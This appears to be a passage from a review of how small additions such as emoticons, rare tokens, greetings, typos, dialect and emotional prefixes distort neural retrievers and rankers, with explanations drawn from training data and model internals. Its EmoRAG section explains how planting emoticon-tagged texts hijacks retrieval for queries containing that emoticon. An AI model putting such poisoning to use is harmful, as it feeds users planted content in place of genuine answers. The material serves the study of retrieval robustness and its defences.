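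## Emoticons, stray tokens and small talk (from 2025)

A few stray characters in a query can reorder the whole list of results because they change every document's score. With most models, adding praise or abuse to one document changes only that document's score. Since 2025, researchers have tested short additions with little or no meaning, including emoticons, odd entries from a model's vocabulary, padding and typing errors. Most of these tests changed the query, but one study added small talk to the document collection.

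### Matching emoticons

An emoticon is a face typed with ordinary characters, such as "(@_@)". *EmoRAG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a query with an emoticon can retrieve texts that contain the same emoticon, even if they have nothing to do with the question. An attacker must first plant those texts in the collection. The query with the emoticon can come from an unsuspecting user or from the attacker.

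Suppose, for example, that the third entry of each vector responds to the emoticon, so that adding the emoticon moves the query from (1, 0, 0) to (0.6, 0, 0.8).

| Text | Vector | Cosine with plain query | Cosine with emoticon query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answer | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.60 |
| Planted text with the emoticon | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 |

The planted text is invisible to ordinary searches but outranks the genuine answer when the query contains the emoticon.

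Zhou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, MS MARCO and a collection of 3.3 million code files. They planted five texts in each collection and retrieved five results per query. Every query and every planted text began and ended with four copies of the emoticon. Because there were five planted texts and five results, the F1 scores in the table equal the share of the top five results that were planted.

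| Retriever | Parameters | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTER | 110 million | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Contriever | 110 million | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2-7B, E5-Mistral, SFR-Embedding and BGE-en-icl | about 7 billion each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the query had no emoticon, no planted text reached the top five.

If an emoticon is five tokens long, eight copies add 40 tokens to a question that may have only ten. The tests with fewer copies are therefore more informative, although they used only Contriever. One emoticon at the start gave an F1 score above 0.92 on all three collections, and two gave 1.00 on nearly all of them. Emoticons at random positions had a weaker effect, and emoticons placed only at the end were ineffective. People are therefore less likely to trigger the effect by accident, because they may well put an emoticon after the question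 mark, as in the paper's own example.

The effect depends on an emoticon's exact characters, not the emotion it expresses. When the query and the planted texts contained different emoticons, the F1 score was essentially zero for all 21 pairs tested. About 83 per cent of the 96 emoticons tested gave scores close to 1, and those with more tokens, and more varied tokens, tended to work best. Emojis, which are single picture characters, were much less effective. The experiments did not include rare ordinary words, so they don't show whether any unusual string would have the same effect.

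Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but their evidence is thin. The two small models already scored at least 0.96, and the large ones differ from them in design and training as well as size. Vector length doesn't explain the effect, since the F1 scores stayed at 0.97 or higher after a switch from the dot product to cosine similarity. The same switch had stopped the planted passages of Zhong and colleagues.

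Emoticons also lowered nDCG on four BEIR datasets, so they can worsen results even when nobody has attacked the collection. One defence had GPT-4o paraphrase each query five times and combined the five answers. This removed the emoticons and cut attack success from about 100 per cent to zero, but it multiplied the computation per query. A trained classifier separated texts with emoticons from clean texts with 99.2 per cent accuracy. However, it detects emoticons whether or not they are part of an attack, and many harmless forum posts contain them.

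### Sticky tokens

Some tokens distort a dense retriever's similarity scores even when the other text doesn't contain them. In 2024, participants in a Kaggle competition noticed this with Sentence-T5, a model that turns sentences into vectors. Adding "lucrarea", Romanian for "the work", to a sentence several times could raise its similarity score with an unrelated sentence. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied such tokens systematically and named them sticky tokens.

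A sticky token pulls the similarity of two sentences towards a typical value, u, which is the average similarity between the vectors of the model's own tokens. For the base version of Sentence-T5, u is about 0.8. Repeating "lucrarea" therefore tends to raise the similarity of sentences that have little in common, but it can lower the similarity of sentences that are nearly identical. Formally, a token is sticky if, for every pair of sentences,

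|similarity after inserting the token n times − u| ≤ ε

whether the copies go at the start, at the end or at random positions. The tolerance ε differs between models. With u = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, a pair that started at 0.65 would have to end up between 0.75 and 0.85.

Testing every token on every pair would take too long, so the detection method narrows the search:

1. Keep only sentence pairs whose similarity is below u.
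2. Discard tokens that the model cannot turn into readable text, or that no ordinary input can produce.
3. Insert each remaining token eight times into one sentence of each of five random pairs, score the changes, and shortlist the top 2 per cent of tokens.
4. Test the shortlisted tokens on all the pairs kept in the first step, and accept those that meet the definition.

The score in the third step is

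(total rise + α × share of pairs that rose) / (total fall + β × share of pairs that fell + similarity of the token alone to the sentence + γ)

where α, β and γ are small constants. The token's own similarity is in the denominator so that a token doesn't score highly just because it is related to the sentence. Because the first step discards pairs above u, the final check confirms only the upward pull.

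Chen and colleagues found 868 sticky tokens in 40 models. The number per model ranged from two in SFR-Embedding-2_R to 103 in gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, with no consistent link to model or vocabulary size. About 7 per cent of the tokens were special markers, such as the one that ends a sequence, and 22 per cent contained characters outside the English alphabet. Others were ordinary English words, such as "heating", "carpet" and "human" in e5-base.

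To measure the harm, they inserted either sticky tokens or randomly chosen normal ones into the texts of several benchmarks. The table gives retrieval scores out of 100.

| Model | SciFact, no insertion | SciFact, normal | SciFact, sticky | NFCorpus, no insertion | NFCorpus, normal | NFCorpus, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5 base | 45.8 | 44.6 | 26.8 | 28.6 | 28.5 | 13.7 |
| Instructor base | 57.9 | 57.7 | 43.5 | 30.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
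| SimCSE BERT base | 33.9 | 33.7 | 29.9 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| E5 base | 71.9 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 37.0 |
| UAE-Large | 73.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 37.6 | 37.7 | 37.8 |

Sentence-T5 and Instructor, both based on T5, had the largest losses. E5 and UAE-Large, the best retrievers in the table, hardly changed, although both have sticky tokens. On ArguAna, sticky tokens did little more harm than normal ones in any of the five models, perhaps because a few extra tokens are only a small part of its long queries.

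The pull towards u harms retrieval because it shrinks the score differences that determine the order. If a good passage scores 0.90 and a poor one 0.70, and sticky tokens change these scores to 0.81 and 0.79, a small disturbance can reverse their order. The same pull limits how much a sticky token helps someone promote a page. The token can raise an irrelevant page to about the typical value, but genuine answers that score higher would still rank above it.

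### Greetings and apologies in the collection

Chat assistants with long-term memory search records of earlier conversations, which are full of greetings and polite phrases. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Risk of Conversational Retrieval*, tested what happens when such filler is stored as separate documents while the queries and genuine documents stay the same.

They used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about past chats, and added short documents until these made up 5 per cent of the collection. The table gives results for Qwen3-Embedding-4B when it received the query without an instruction.

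| Added documents | nDCG over the top five | Average rank of the highest filler document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.362 | – |
| Greetings ("How can I assist you today?") | 0.223 | 1.6 |
| Confirmations ("Got it.") | 0.243 | 1.9 |
| Apologies ("I'm sorry to hear that.") | 0.245 | 2.0 |
| Suggestions ("You might want to try this.") | 0.263 | 2.0 |
| Fragments of data in JSON format | 0.249 | 2.0 |
| Error logs | 0.300 | 4.1 |

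Greetings lowered nDCG by 38 per cent and apologies lowered it by 32 per cent. Wording didn't have to be emotional to lower the score, since greetings did more damage than apologies and fragments of machine-readable data did almost as much.

A small fall in the right document's rank can cause a drop this large. If the only relevant document moves from first to second place, the query's nDCG falls from 1 to 0.63. If it moves from fifth to sixth, it drops out of the top five and the query scores zero. In both examples that Chen and colleagues print, filler pushed the right document from fifth place to sixth. The practical harm therefore depends on how many results the assistant reads.

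Adding a short instruction before the query largely restored the ranking. In the same two examples, it moved the right document to first place and removed the filler from the top results. The Qwen3 models were built to follow such instructions, so developers can avoid most of the problem by including one with each query.

The results were less uniform on LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations. Filler did no measurable harm when each document held a single turn of dialogue. With ten turns per document, it lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's nDCG from 0.373 to 0.309 and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 0.437 to 0.391, but the smallest model's score barely changed. With an instruction, no model's nDCG fell by more than 0.002.

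Other model families were much less affected. Several GTE models and Stella had milder losses on LongMemEval, and Contriever and E5 were largely unaffected in further tests. Chen and colleagues could not tell which part of Qwen3's training makes it different, because its developers have not published enough about their data.

### Padding, formal wording and typing errors

Ordinary users pad their queries and make typing errors. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how such changes affect retrieval. They had GPT-4o rewrite each query fifteen times: five with redundant information, five in a more formal tone, and five in a more ambiguous form. They also used a program to add typing errors to 10 or 25 per cent of the words by replacing letters with those on neighbouring keys.

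In one example, the original query is "when does the cannes film festival take place". The redundant version begins "I'm curious to know the specific dates" and then describes the festival as an event that attracts film-makers from all over the world. The formal version is "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?"

The table gives recall in the top five for BGE-base, a dense retriever, and for BM25 applied to the document text. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

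| Dataset and model | Original | Redundant | Formal | Ambiguous | Errors, 10% | Errors, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BGE | 64.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Natural Questions, BM25 | 35.9% | 23.6% | 32.8% | 23.6% | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| HotpotQA, BGE | 71.8% | 66.9% | 69.3% | 64.5% | 62.9% | 47.8% |
| HotpotQA, BM25 | 60.8% | 44.7% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 41.9% |
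| BioASQ, BGE | 36.1% | 33.0% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| BioASQ, BM25 | 45.2% | 25.0% | 37.9% | 33.4% | 35.9% | 29.9% |

Redundant text harmed BM25 more than BGE on all three datasets. This follows from BM25's formula, which adds a term to the sum for each extra query word. Documents that contain "celebrates" and "professionals" then gain points on a question about dates. However, the padding was mostly on topic, so these figures don't measure the effect of unrelated small talk.

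A formal tone was usually the least harmful change. It lowered BGE's recall by one to three percentage points, although the rewrites also changed some vocabulary. Ambiguous versions did more harm, but some of that loss is reasonable because an unclear question may have a different best answer.

Perçin and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that word-matching methods withstand typing errors better than dense retrievers. With errors in a quarter of the words, BM25's recall on Natural Questions fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 30 for BGE, but BM25 had started much lower and lost a larger share of its recall. On BioASQ, BM25 lost more by either measure. The study did not include rerankers, so it doesn't show whether they would repair the order.

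### When the wording changes whether a system searches

In adaptive RAG, a language model decides whether to search and what to search for, so the wording of a question can affect the result before any retriever runs. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested two such systems. DRAGIN searches when the model's next-word probabilities suggest that it is uncertain. Search-o1 has the model write search queries while it reasons.

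The researchers had a language model rewrite questions to be more casual, harder to read or less grammatical, or to be phrased as statements or orders. They used a program to add misspellings and had people write two more versions of 600 of the questions. The human rewrites changed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's decision to search in up to 55 per cent of cases, including those where only one of the two rewrites changed it.

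Search-o1, using the model QwQ-32B and BM25, correctly answered 63.4 per cent of a set of questions that require several facts. Misspelling the questions lowered this to 50.6 per cent. Some questions were heavily misspelled, such as one that begins "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme". Accuracy also fell with Contriever, a dense retriever, from 59.2 per cent to 45.8 per cent for misspelled questions and 43.4 per cent for human rewrites.

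The human rewrites were usually shorter and kept most of the meaning, but they could lead to irrelevant searches later on. In one example, a person rewrote a question about the directors of two films, including *Harvest: 3,000 Years*. The system's first two searches were almost the same as for the original question. By the fourth, it was looking for a "korean movie director", although the film is Ethiopian, and it found none of the evidence it needed. Because each search in these systems influences the next, a small change in wording can matter more than its effect on a single ranking suggests.

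### Political slant and dialect

A question's phrasing can also reveal something about the person asking it. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested five dense retrievers and BM25 on two identity signals, political slant and dialect. The signals were in the wording of the question rather than in added statements such as "I am a conservative".

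For the political test, a language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries about news stories. Both queries in a pair covered the same story from the same angle, but one leaned left and the other right. One query asks whether a higher minimum wage is "a fair way to reduce inequality", while its counterpart asks whether it would "unfairly distribute job losses". The researchers measured the slant of the top ten results as

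lean = (number of right-leaning articles − number of left-leaning articles) / 10

and subtracted the left query's value from the right query's. A retriever that ignored slant would have an average difference of 0.

For the dialect test, they took 4,999 health questions in what they call White Mainstream English and used software to add features of African American Language. The retriever had to find the doctor's original reply among 112,165. The last column of the table shows the average drop in reciprocal rank (one divided by the reply's position).

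| Retriever | Political difference in lean | Loss of reciprocal rank from dialect |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.024 |

The political differences are statistically significant but small. Swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so a difference of 0.045 amounts to one such swap in every four or five pairs of queries. A loss of 0.05 in reciprocal rank is equivalent to the correct reply falling from first to second place for one question in ten.

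Tang and colleagues argue that the political effect goes beyond vocabulary, because most of it remained after they adjusted for how strongly each query's words were associated with one side. But most of BM25's difference also remained (0.038 out of 0.043), even though BM25 can respond only to words. The adjustment therefore misses some effects of vocabulary, and word choice may also explain part of what remains for dense retrievers. Besides, a question about job losses should return more articles about job losses, whoever asks it.

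The loss from dialect is harder to defend, since the rewritten question has the same answer. The researchers warn that their software probably exaggerates the effect, because it also produced unnatural phrases such as "how might can that renal functions be monitored". Real questions showed a gap in the same direction for all six retrievers, although the gap was not statistically significant for BGE-large. The real questions in the two dialects covered different health topics, which could account for part of the gap. Translating questions into White Mainstream English before the search did not close the gap.

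### Emotional prefixes

People also tell chatbots how they feel before asking a question. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before test questions. One angry sentence was "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" They measured how often language models answered correctly on six benchmarks, including mathematics, medicine and social reasoning.

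Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, four models answered between 93.9 and 95.0 per cent correctly without a prefix. Adding one changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +0.5 percentage points. Happy prefixes raised accuracy in all four models, by at most about 0.2 points, and angry ones lowered it in all four. No single emotion consistently helped across the six benchmarks. Paraphrasing the question itself lowered accuracy more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The prefixes' effects varied most in social reasoning, where a speaker's feelings are more likely to matter to the task.

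Stronger wording made little difference. On medical questions, "I am extremely afraid" had about the same effect as "I am afraid". Prefixes written by people and by GPT-4o gave similar results, though this comparison used only 219 questions and one model.

Zhao and colleagues did not measure retrieval or ranking, so their results don't show that emotional prefixes are harmless in search queries. A language model that receives the whole question can still solve it despite an angry opening, but a dense retriever has to represent both in a single vector. Researchers could measure the effect on search by comparing neutral and charged sentences in queries or documents.

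## Why unrelated words change scores

Any word in a neural ranker's input can change the score, but that alone doesn't explain why the same few words lower the scores of pages on many subjects, or why a greeting can outrank an answer. Researchers have tested three main causes. A model may learn from its training labels what relevant documents usually look like, whatever the query. It may rely on shortcuts, such as how early in a document the query's words appear. Or it may give higher scores to passages that mention an answer it learned in pretraining.

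### Documents that look relevant to any query

The people who build training data label only a small share of the documents. If the documents they mark as relevant have a common style, a model can learn to reward that style. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* calls this a relevance prior, written P(R | d), which is the probability that document d is marked relevant when the query is unknown.

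A dense retriever could encode a prior over documents in one entry of its vectors. Suppose the first entry of every query vector is 1, and training gives a high first entry to documents that resemble the labelled ones. A document with the vector (0.4, 0.8) scores 0.80 for the query (1, 0.5) and 0.56 for the query (1, 0.2). If an added word lowers the document's first entry to 0.1, both scores fall by 0.3, although the queries differ.

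To test whether retrievers can learn a prior, the researchers built one into the training data. They took 1,000 questions with their answers from Stack Exchange and about 200,000 other answers of similar length and topic, and put the string "[X]" in front of some answers. In one version, 90 per cent of the relevant answers and 10 per cent of the others had the string. In another, all the relevant answers had it and none of the others did. In the control version, half of each group had it. They trained two small retrievers on each version and tested them on new questions, where half the relevant answers had the string.

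The retrievers trained on the biased versions ranked relevant answers lower when "[X]" was missing, and the gap grew with the bias in the training data. The control retrievers and BM25 showed no such gap. The string means nothing, so its effect must have come from the training data, which is strong evidence that biased labels can make an irrelevant insertion affect rankings.

The evidence about real retrievers is weaker. The researchers trained a simple classifier to estimate the prior from a document's vector alone:

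prior = σ(w · d + b)

Here d is the document's vector, w and b are learned, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The classifier gave a relevant document a higher prior than an unlabelled one about 93 per cent of the time on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The figure was 76 per cent for Natural Questions, about 62 for MS MARCO and about 50, no better than guessing, for SciFact. Documents with high priors tended to be self-contained explanations of mainstream topics. Those with low priors included fragments, practical step-by-step guides and badly formatted or commercial pages.

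Three high-performing retrievers generally ranked relevant documents higher when the documents had higher priors. Length could explain part of this, because longer documents tend to have higher priors. So the researchers matched 1,000 high-prior Wikipedia paragraphs with low-prior ones that were similar in length, vocabulary and number of names, and had a language model write queries for each. The retrievers still found the high-prior paragraphs more easily, and the gap was much smaller for BM25.

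However, the matched paragraphs still covered different subjects. In one pair, one paragraph was about the National Railway Museum in York and the other was about a commercial building in a small Iowa town. A retriever may handle the museum paragraph better because its underlying language model was trained on more text about the museum, rather than because of biased labels. The researchers describe the results on real retrievers as an association, not proof of a cause.

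### When a preference for machine-written text appears

Earlier studies, which tested only fully trained retrievers, found that dense retrievers rank text written by language models above human text with the same content. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) compared retrievers before and after they were trained on relevance labels. They mixed human passages with versions rewritten by Llama 2. The table gives two nDCG scores for the first result, one counting only the human version as relevant and the other counting only the Llama 2 version.

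| Retriever | SciFact, before (human / machine) | SciFact, after MS MARCO training | Natural Questions, before | Natural Questions, after MS MARCO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 27.7 / 22.7 | 24.0 / 31.0 | 23.5 / 19.6 | 25.9 / 32.5 |
| E5 | 5.3 / 20.3 | 9.3 / 13.7 | 33.2 / 19.7 | 11.2 / 13.3 |
| AugTriever, version 1 | 21.7 / 24.3 | 3.0 / 6.7 | 7.7 / 21.8 | 9.6 / 8.9 |
| AugTriever, version 2 | 24.7 / 22.7 | 3.0 / 6.3 | 10.6 / 28.4 | 8.7 / 9.2 |

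Before training on MS MARCO, the retrievers had no common preference, but afterwards they scored the machine-written versions higher in seven of the eight cases. Xion and Nejdl's figures only partly support their conclusion that this training consistently shifts rankings towards machine-written text. On Natural Questions, both versions of AugTriever favoured machine-written text far more before the training than after. E5 and AugTriever also became worse, usually much worse, at finding either version, so their training may have had other problems.

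A second experiment gives clearer evidence because it changed only whether humans or a model wrote the training passages. After training on human passages from Natural Questions, Contriever scored 41.7 for human text and 14.6 for machine text. After training on Llama 2's versions of the same passages, it scored 22.1 for human text and 36.7 for machine text. The other three retrievers also shifted towards machine text, although one still favoured human text.

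Lower perplexity doesn't explain why retrievers prefer machine text, although it has been proposed as the reason. Xion and Nejdl tested this explanation by measuring perplexity with each retriever's own encoder. On SciFact, Contriever gave the lower-perplexity passage the higher relevance score in 42.2 per cent of pairs, or 46.1 per cent after MS MARCO training, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

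### Shortcuts in dense retrievers

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested whether simple features of a text can matter more than whether it contains the answer. They used Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts, and turned the facts into questions such as "When was Seyhun born?" For each feature, they built 250 pairs of documents:

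- Brevity: the sentence with the answer alone, or followed by the rest of the article.
- Position: the answer at the start of the document, or at the end.
- Literal match: the name as it appears in the query, or another form of it, such as "Houshang Seyhoun".
- Repetition: the answer followed by two sentences that repeat the name, or by two that don't.

The retrievers tended to give the first version of each pair the higher score. Fayyaz and colleagues measured this with a paired t-test:

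t = average difference in score / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

With 250 pairs, a t of about 15.8 means that the average difference equals one standard deviation. In the literal-match test, t was about 14 for Contriever trained on MS MARCO and 17 for Dragon+, another dense retriever. The preference was therefore consistent, but t does not measure how many places a document would move in a real ranking.

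Fayyaz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that unrelated sentences dilute the answer because one vector has to represent the whole document. Suppose a document's vector were the average of its sentences' vectors. If the answer sentence had a dot product of 0.9 with the query and three other sentences had 0.1 each, the document would score (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3. The dilution explanation fits the many experiments in which unrelated sentences lowered a passage's score, but not the cases in which they raised it.

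Some of these preferences are reasonable, because a short document that gives the answer may be more useful than a long one, and a document that repeats a name is more likely to be about that person. They become clear errors when they combine to favour a document without the answer. In the final test, one document repeated the name twice and added a sentence about the subject that did not answer the question. The other document had the answer between two blocks of unrelated sentences.

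One test used pairs of documents in which only one document answered the question. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the title and said that the game received mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of text about a Nigerian town. Six dense retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in 0.4 to 2.4 per cent of pairs. ColBERTv2 did so in 7.6 per cent and ReasonIR, a larger dense retriever, in 8.0 per cent. Few real documents look like the one with the answer, so these rates aren't estimates of how often ordinary searches fail.

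### How training data creates a position bias

One of these shortcuts can come from the training data. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, retrievers came to favour whichever part of a document had held the answers in training. The researchers divided Wikipedia articles into thirds, had a language model write questions that only one third could answer, and kept a question only if three rerankers all scored the intended third clearly above the others.

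Eight models were each trained four times, with the answers all in the first third of the documents, all in the middle third, all in the last third, or spread evenly. Each training set had about 41,000 questions and the same mix of document lengths. Before this training, models that read text in both directions slightly favoured the beginning of documents, and those that read from left to right favoured the end. The training data could reverse these tendencies.

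One of the models was Qwen3-0.6B. When the answer was near the start of a test passage, its nDCG was 0.672 after training on early answers and 0.415 after training on late ones. When the answer came late, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702. Yu and colleagues summarise such differences as

position sensitivity = 1 − lowest nDCG / highest nDCG

where the two scores come from different answer positions. If a model scores 0.42 at its worst position and 0.70 at its best, its sensitivity is 0.4. Balanced training reduced Qwen's sensitivity to 0.068, from 0.409 after training on late answers.

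Ordinary benchmarks can hide position bias. In FEVER, most of the evidence is near the beginning of the documents. The eight models averaged an nDCG of 0.491 there when trained on early answers, compared with 0.357 after balanced training. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, balanced training did better, scoring 0.393 compared with 0.351 for training on early answers. Developers who choose models by their scores on datasets like FEVER may therefore select for position bias.

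This evidence is causal because the researchers changed only the position of the answers in training, but it covers just dense retrievers. Yu and colleagues cite one study in which rerankers learned a position bias from their training data and another in which cross-encoders were robust to position.

### Answers the model already knows

Biased relevance labels and training passages can't account for preferences that come from pretraining. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether a retriever favours passages that contain the answer its language model expects. One of their queries asks for the citizenship of Mukul Roy. They compared the passages "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Before the comparison, they measured how strongly the model expected the first answer:

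x = log p(India) − log p(Bulgaria)

Here p is the probability the model gives each word as the end of a sentence about his citizenship. If the two probabilities were 0.60 and 0.02, x would be about 3.4, using natural logarithms.

A harder test compared "Mukul Roy died in India" with "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Only the second is about citizenship, whether or not it is true, so a retriever that followed the question closely would always rank it higher. For each retriever, the researchers used 1,000 facts for which the model gave the usual answer a higher probability than the alternative. For five of the eight retrievers, the table shows the correlation between x and the difference in the two passages' retrieval scores.

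| Retriever | Both about citizenship: correlation | Expected answer ranked higher | Wrong topic against wrong country: correlation | Wrong topic ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

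All the correlations are positive, but they leave most of the variation in score differences unexplained. A correlation of 0.52 explains about 27 per cent of it, and one of 0.13 explains less than 2 per cent. The correlations were also positive for every model when Avigad and colleagues measured x with the original language models, before retrieval training. This suggests that the expected answers come at least partly from pretraining.

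An Indian name and the word "India" often occur together, and this association could raise both the model's expectation and the passage's score. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a retriever recalls the answer and then searches for it. Avigad and colleagues also found a preference for known answers in a natural collection, using questions with several correct answers. But well-known answers may appear in more passages, or in clearer ones, which could also improve their ranks.

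### Inside a cross-encoder

A cross-encoder has no separate document vector, so its response to added words depends on what happens between its layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a match score s for each token and turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Suppose a query word attends to two words in a passage with match scores of 2 and 0. Their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third word with a match score of 2 changes the weights to 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. The added word receives almost half of the attention, which changes the query word's vector.

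Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, studied three rerankers: MiniLM and two sizes of monoBERT. They blocked attention between different parts of the input and measured how much the rankings suffered. They also compared the heads' attention for relevant and non-relevant passages. All three rerankers work in roughly the same stages:

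1. In the early and middle layers, the query and the passage exchange information, and some heads connect identical words.
2. In later layers, heads connect words with related meanings, and information about relevance collects in the query's tokens.
3. In the last few layers, this information moves to the marker at the start of the input, which determines the score.

The attention heads that connect identical words may help explain why pasting the query into a passage is so effective. In the larger monoBERT, two heads were best at separating relevant passages from random ones, but they no longer stood out when the non-relevant passages shared many words with the query.

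Vast and colleagues also found early evidence that MiniLM responds mainly to signs that a passage is *not* relevant. Some of its attention heads were more active when the passage didn't match the query. In another test, the researchers blocked all attention except the marker's attention to itself, then gradually increased the weight on that attention. MiniLM's predicted relevance rose with the weight (a correlation of 0.92), even though the passage had nothing to do with the query. For the larger monoBERT, the correlation was only 0.14. This test used a single query and passage, and blocking almost all attention puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

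### How well the explanations fit the known cases

None of these six studies tested the recurring demotion words, emoticons, greetings or unreadable strings described earlier, so any link to them is an inference.

A learned prior is the most natural explanation for words such as "acceptable", which lowered pages for many unrelated queries, and it could also explain some of the promoting words. "Wikipedia" and "earthquakes" would suit an educational page, and MS MARCO documents with high priors tend to be educational. But Wang and colleagues found no strong association between the recurring words and the relevance labels. They also attacked a BERT cross-encoder, while the evidence for learned priors comes from dense retrievers. Another possible explanation is that the ranker responded to signs of non-relevance, as MiniLM appears to. However, the monoBERT models, which are closer to the ranker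 Wang and colleagues attacked, mostly didn't respond this way. Stored answers can't explain these words, since "acceptable" answers neither a query about lymphoma in dogs nor one about cheap internet.

Literal matching fits the emoticon results well. A planted text reached the top results only when it contained exactly the same emoticon as the query. A learned prior would have lifted the planted texts for ordinary queries too, which didn't happen. Contriever, one of the retrievers affected, also favoured literal matches in the tests by Fayyaz and colleagues. However, literal matching doesn't explain why one emoticon can outweigh all the words of a question.

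The greetings are harder to explain. Contriever favoured short documents but was largely unaffected by the greetings, so a preference for brevity doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation. A prior learned from labels should rank "Got it." low, because it doesn't resemble a self-contained explanation of a mainstream topic. Adding an instruction to the query removed most of the harm, so the cause can't lie in the documents alone. It may be specific to how the Qwen3 retrievers learned to encode queries.

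A learned prior is also a poor explanation for the unreadable strings. The priors of different retrievers agreed moderately well, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.69, but a string made for one retriever usually failed on another. Short length doesn't explain the strings' high scores either, because random strings of the same length ranked far down the list. Literal matching of word fragments probably contributed, since strings without letters succeeded less often. The rest of the effect may arise because ordinary training rarely, if ever, compares such strings with real answers. Little in training therefore keeps their scores low, and a search of 50,000 steps can find one that scores highly. Researchers could test this by training a retriever with many such strings as wrong answers, then searching for new strings that score highly on it.
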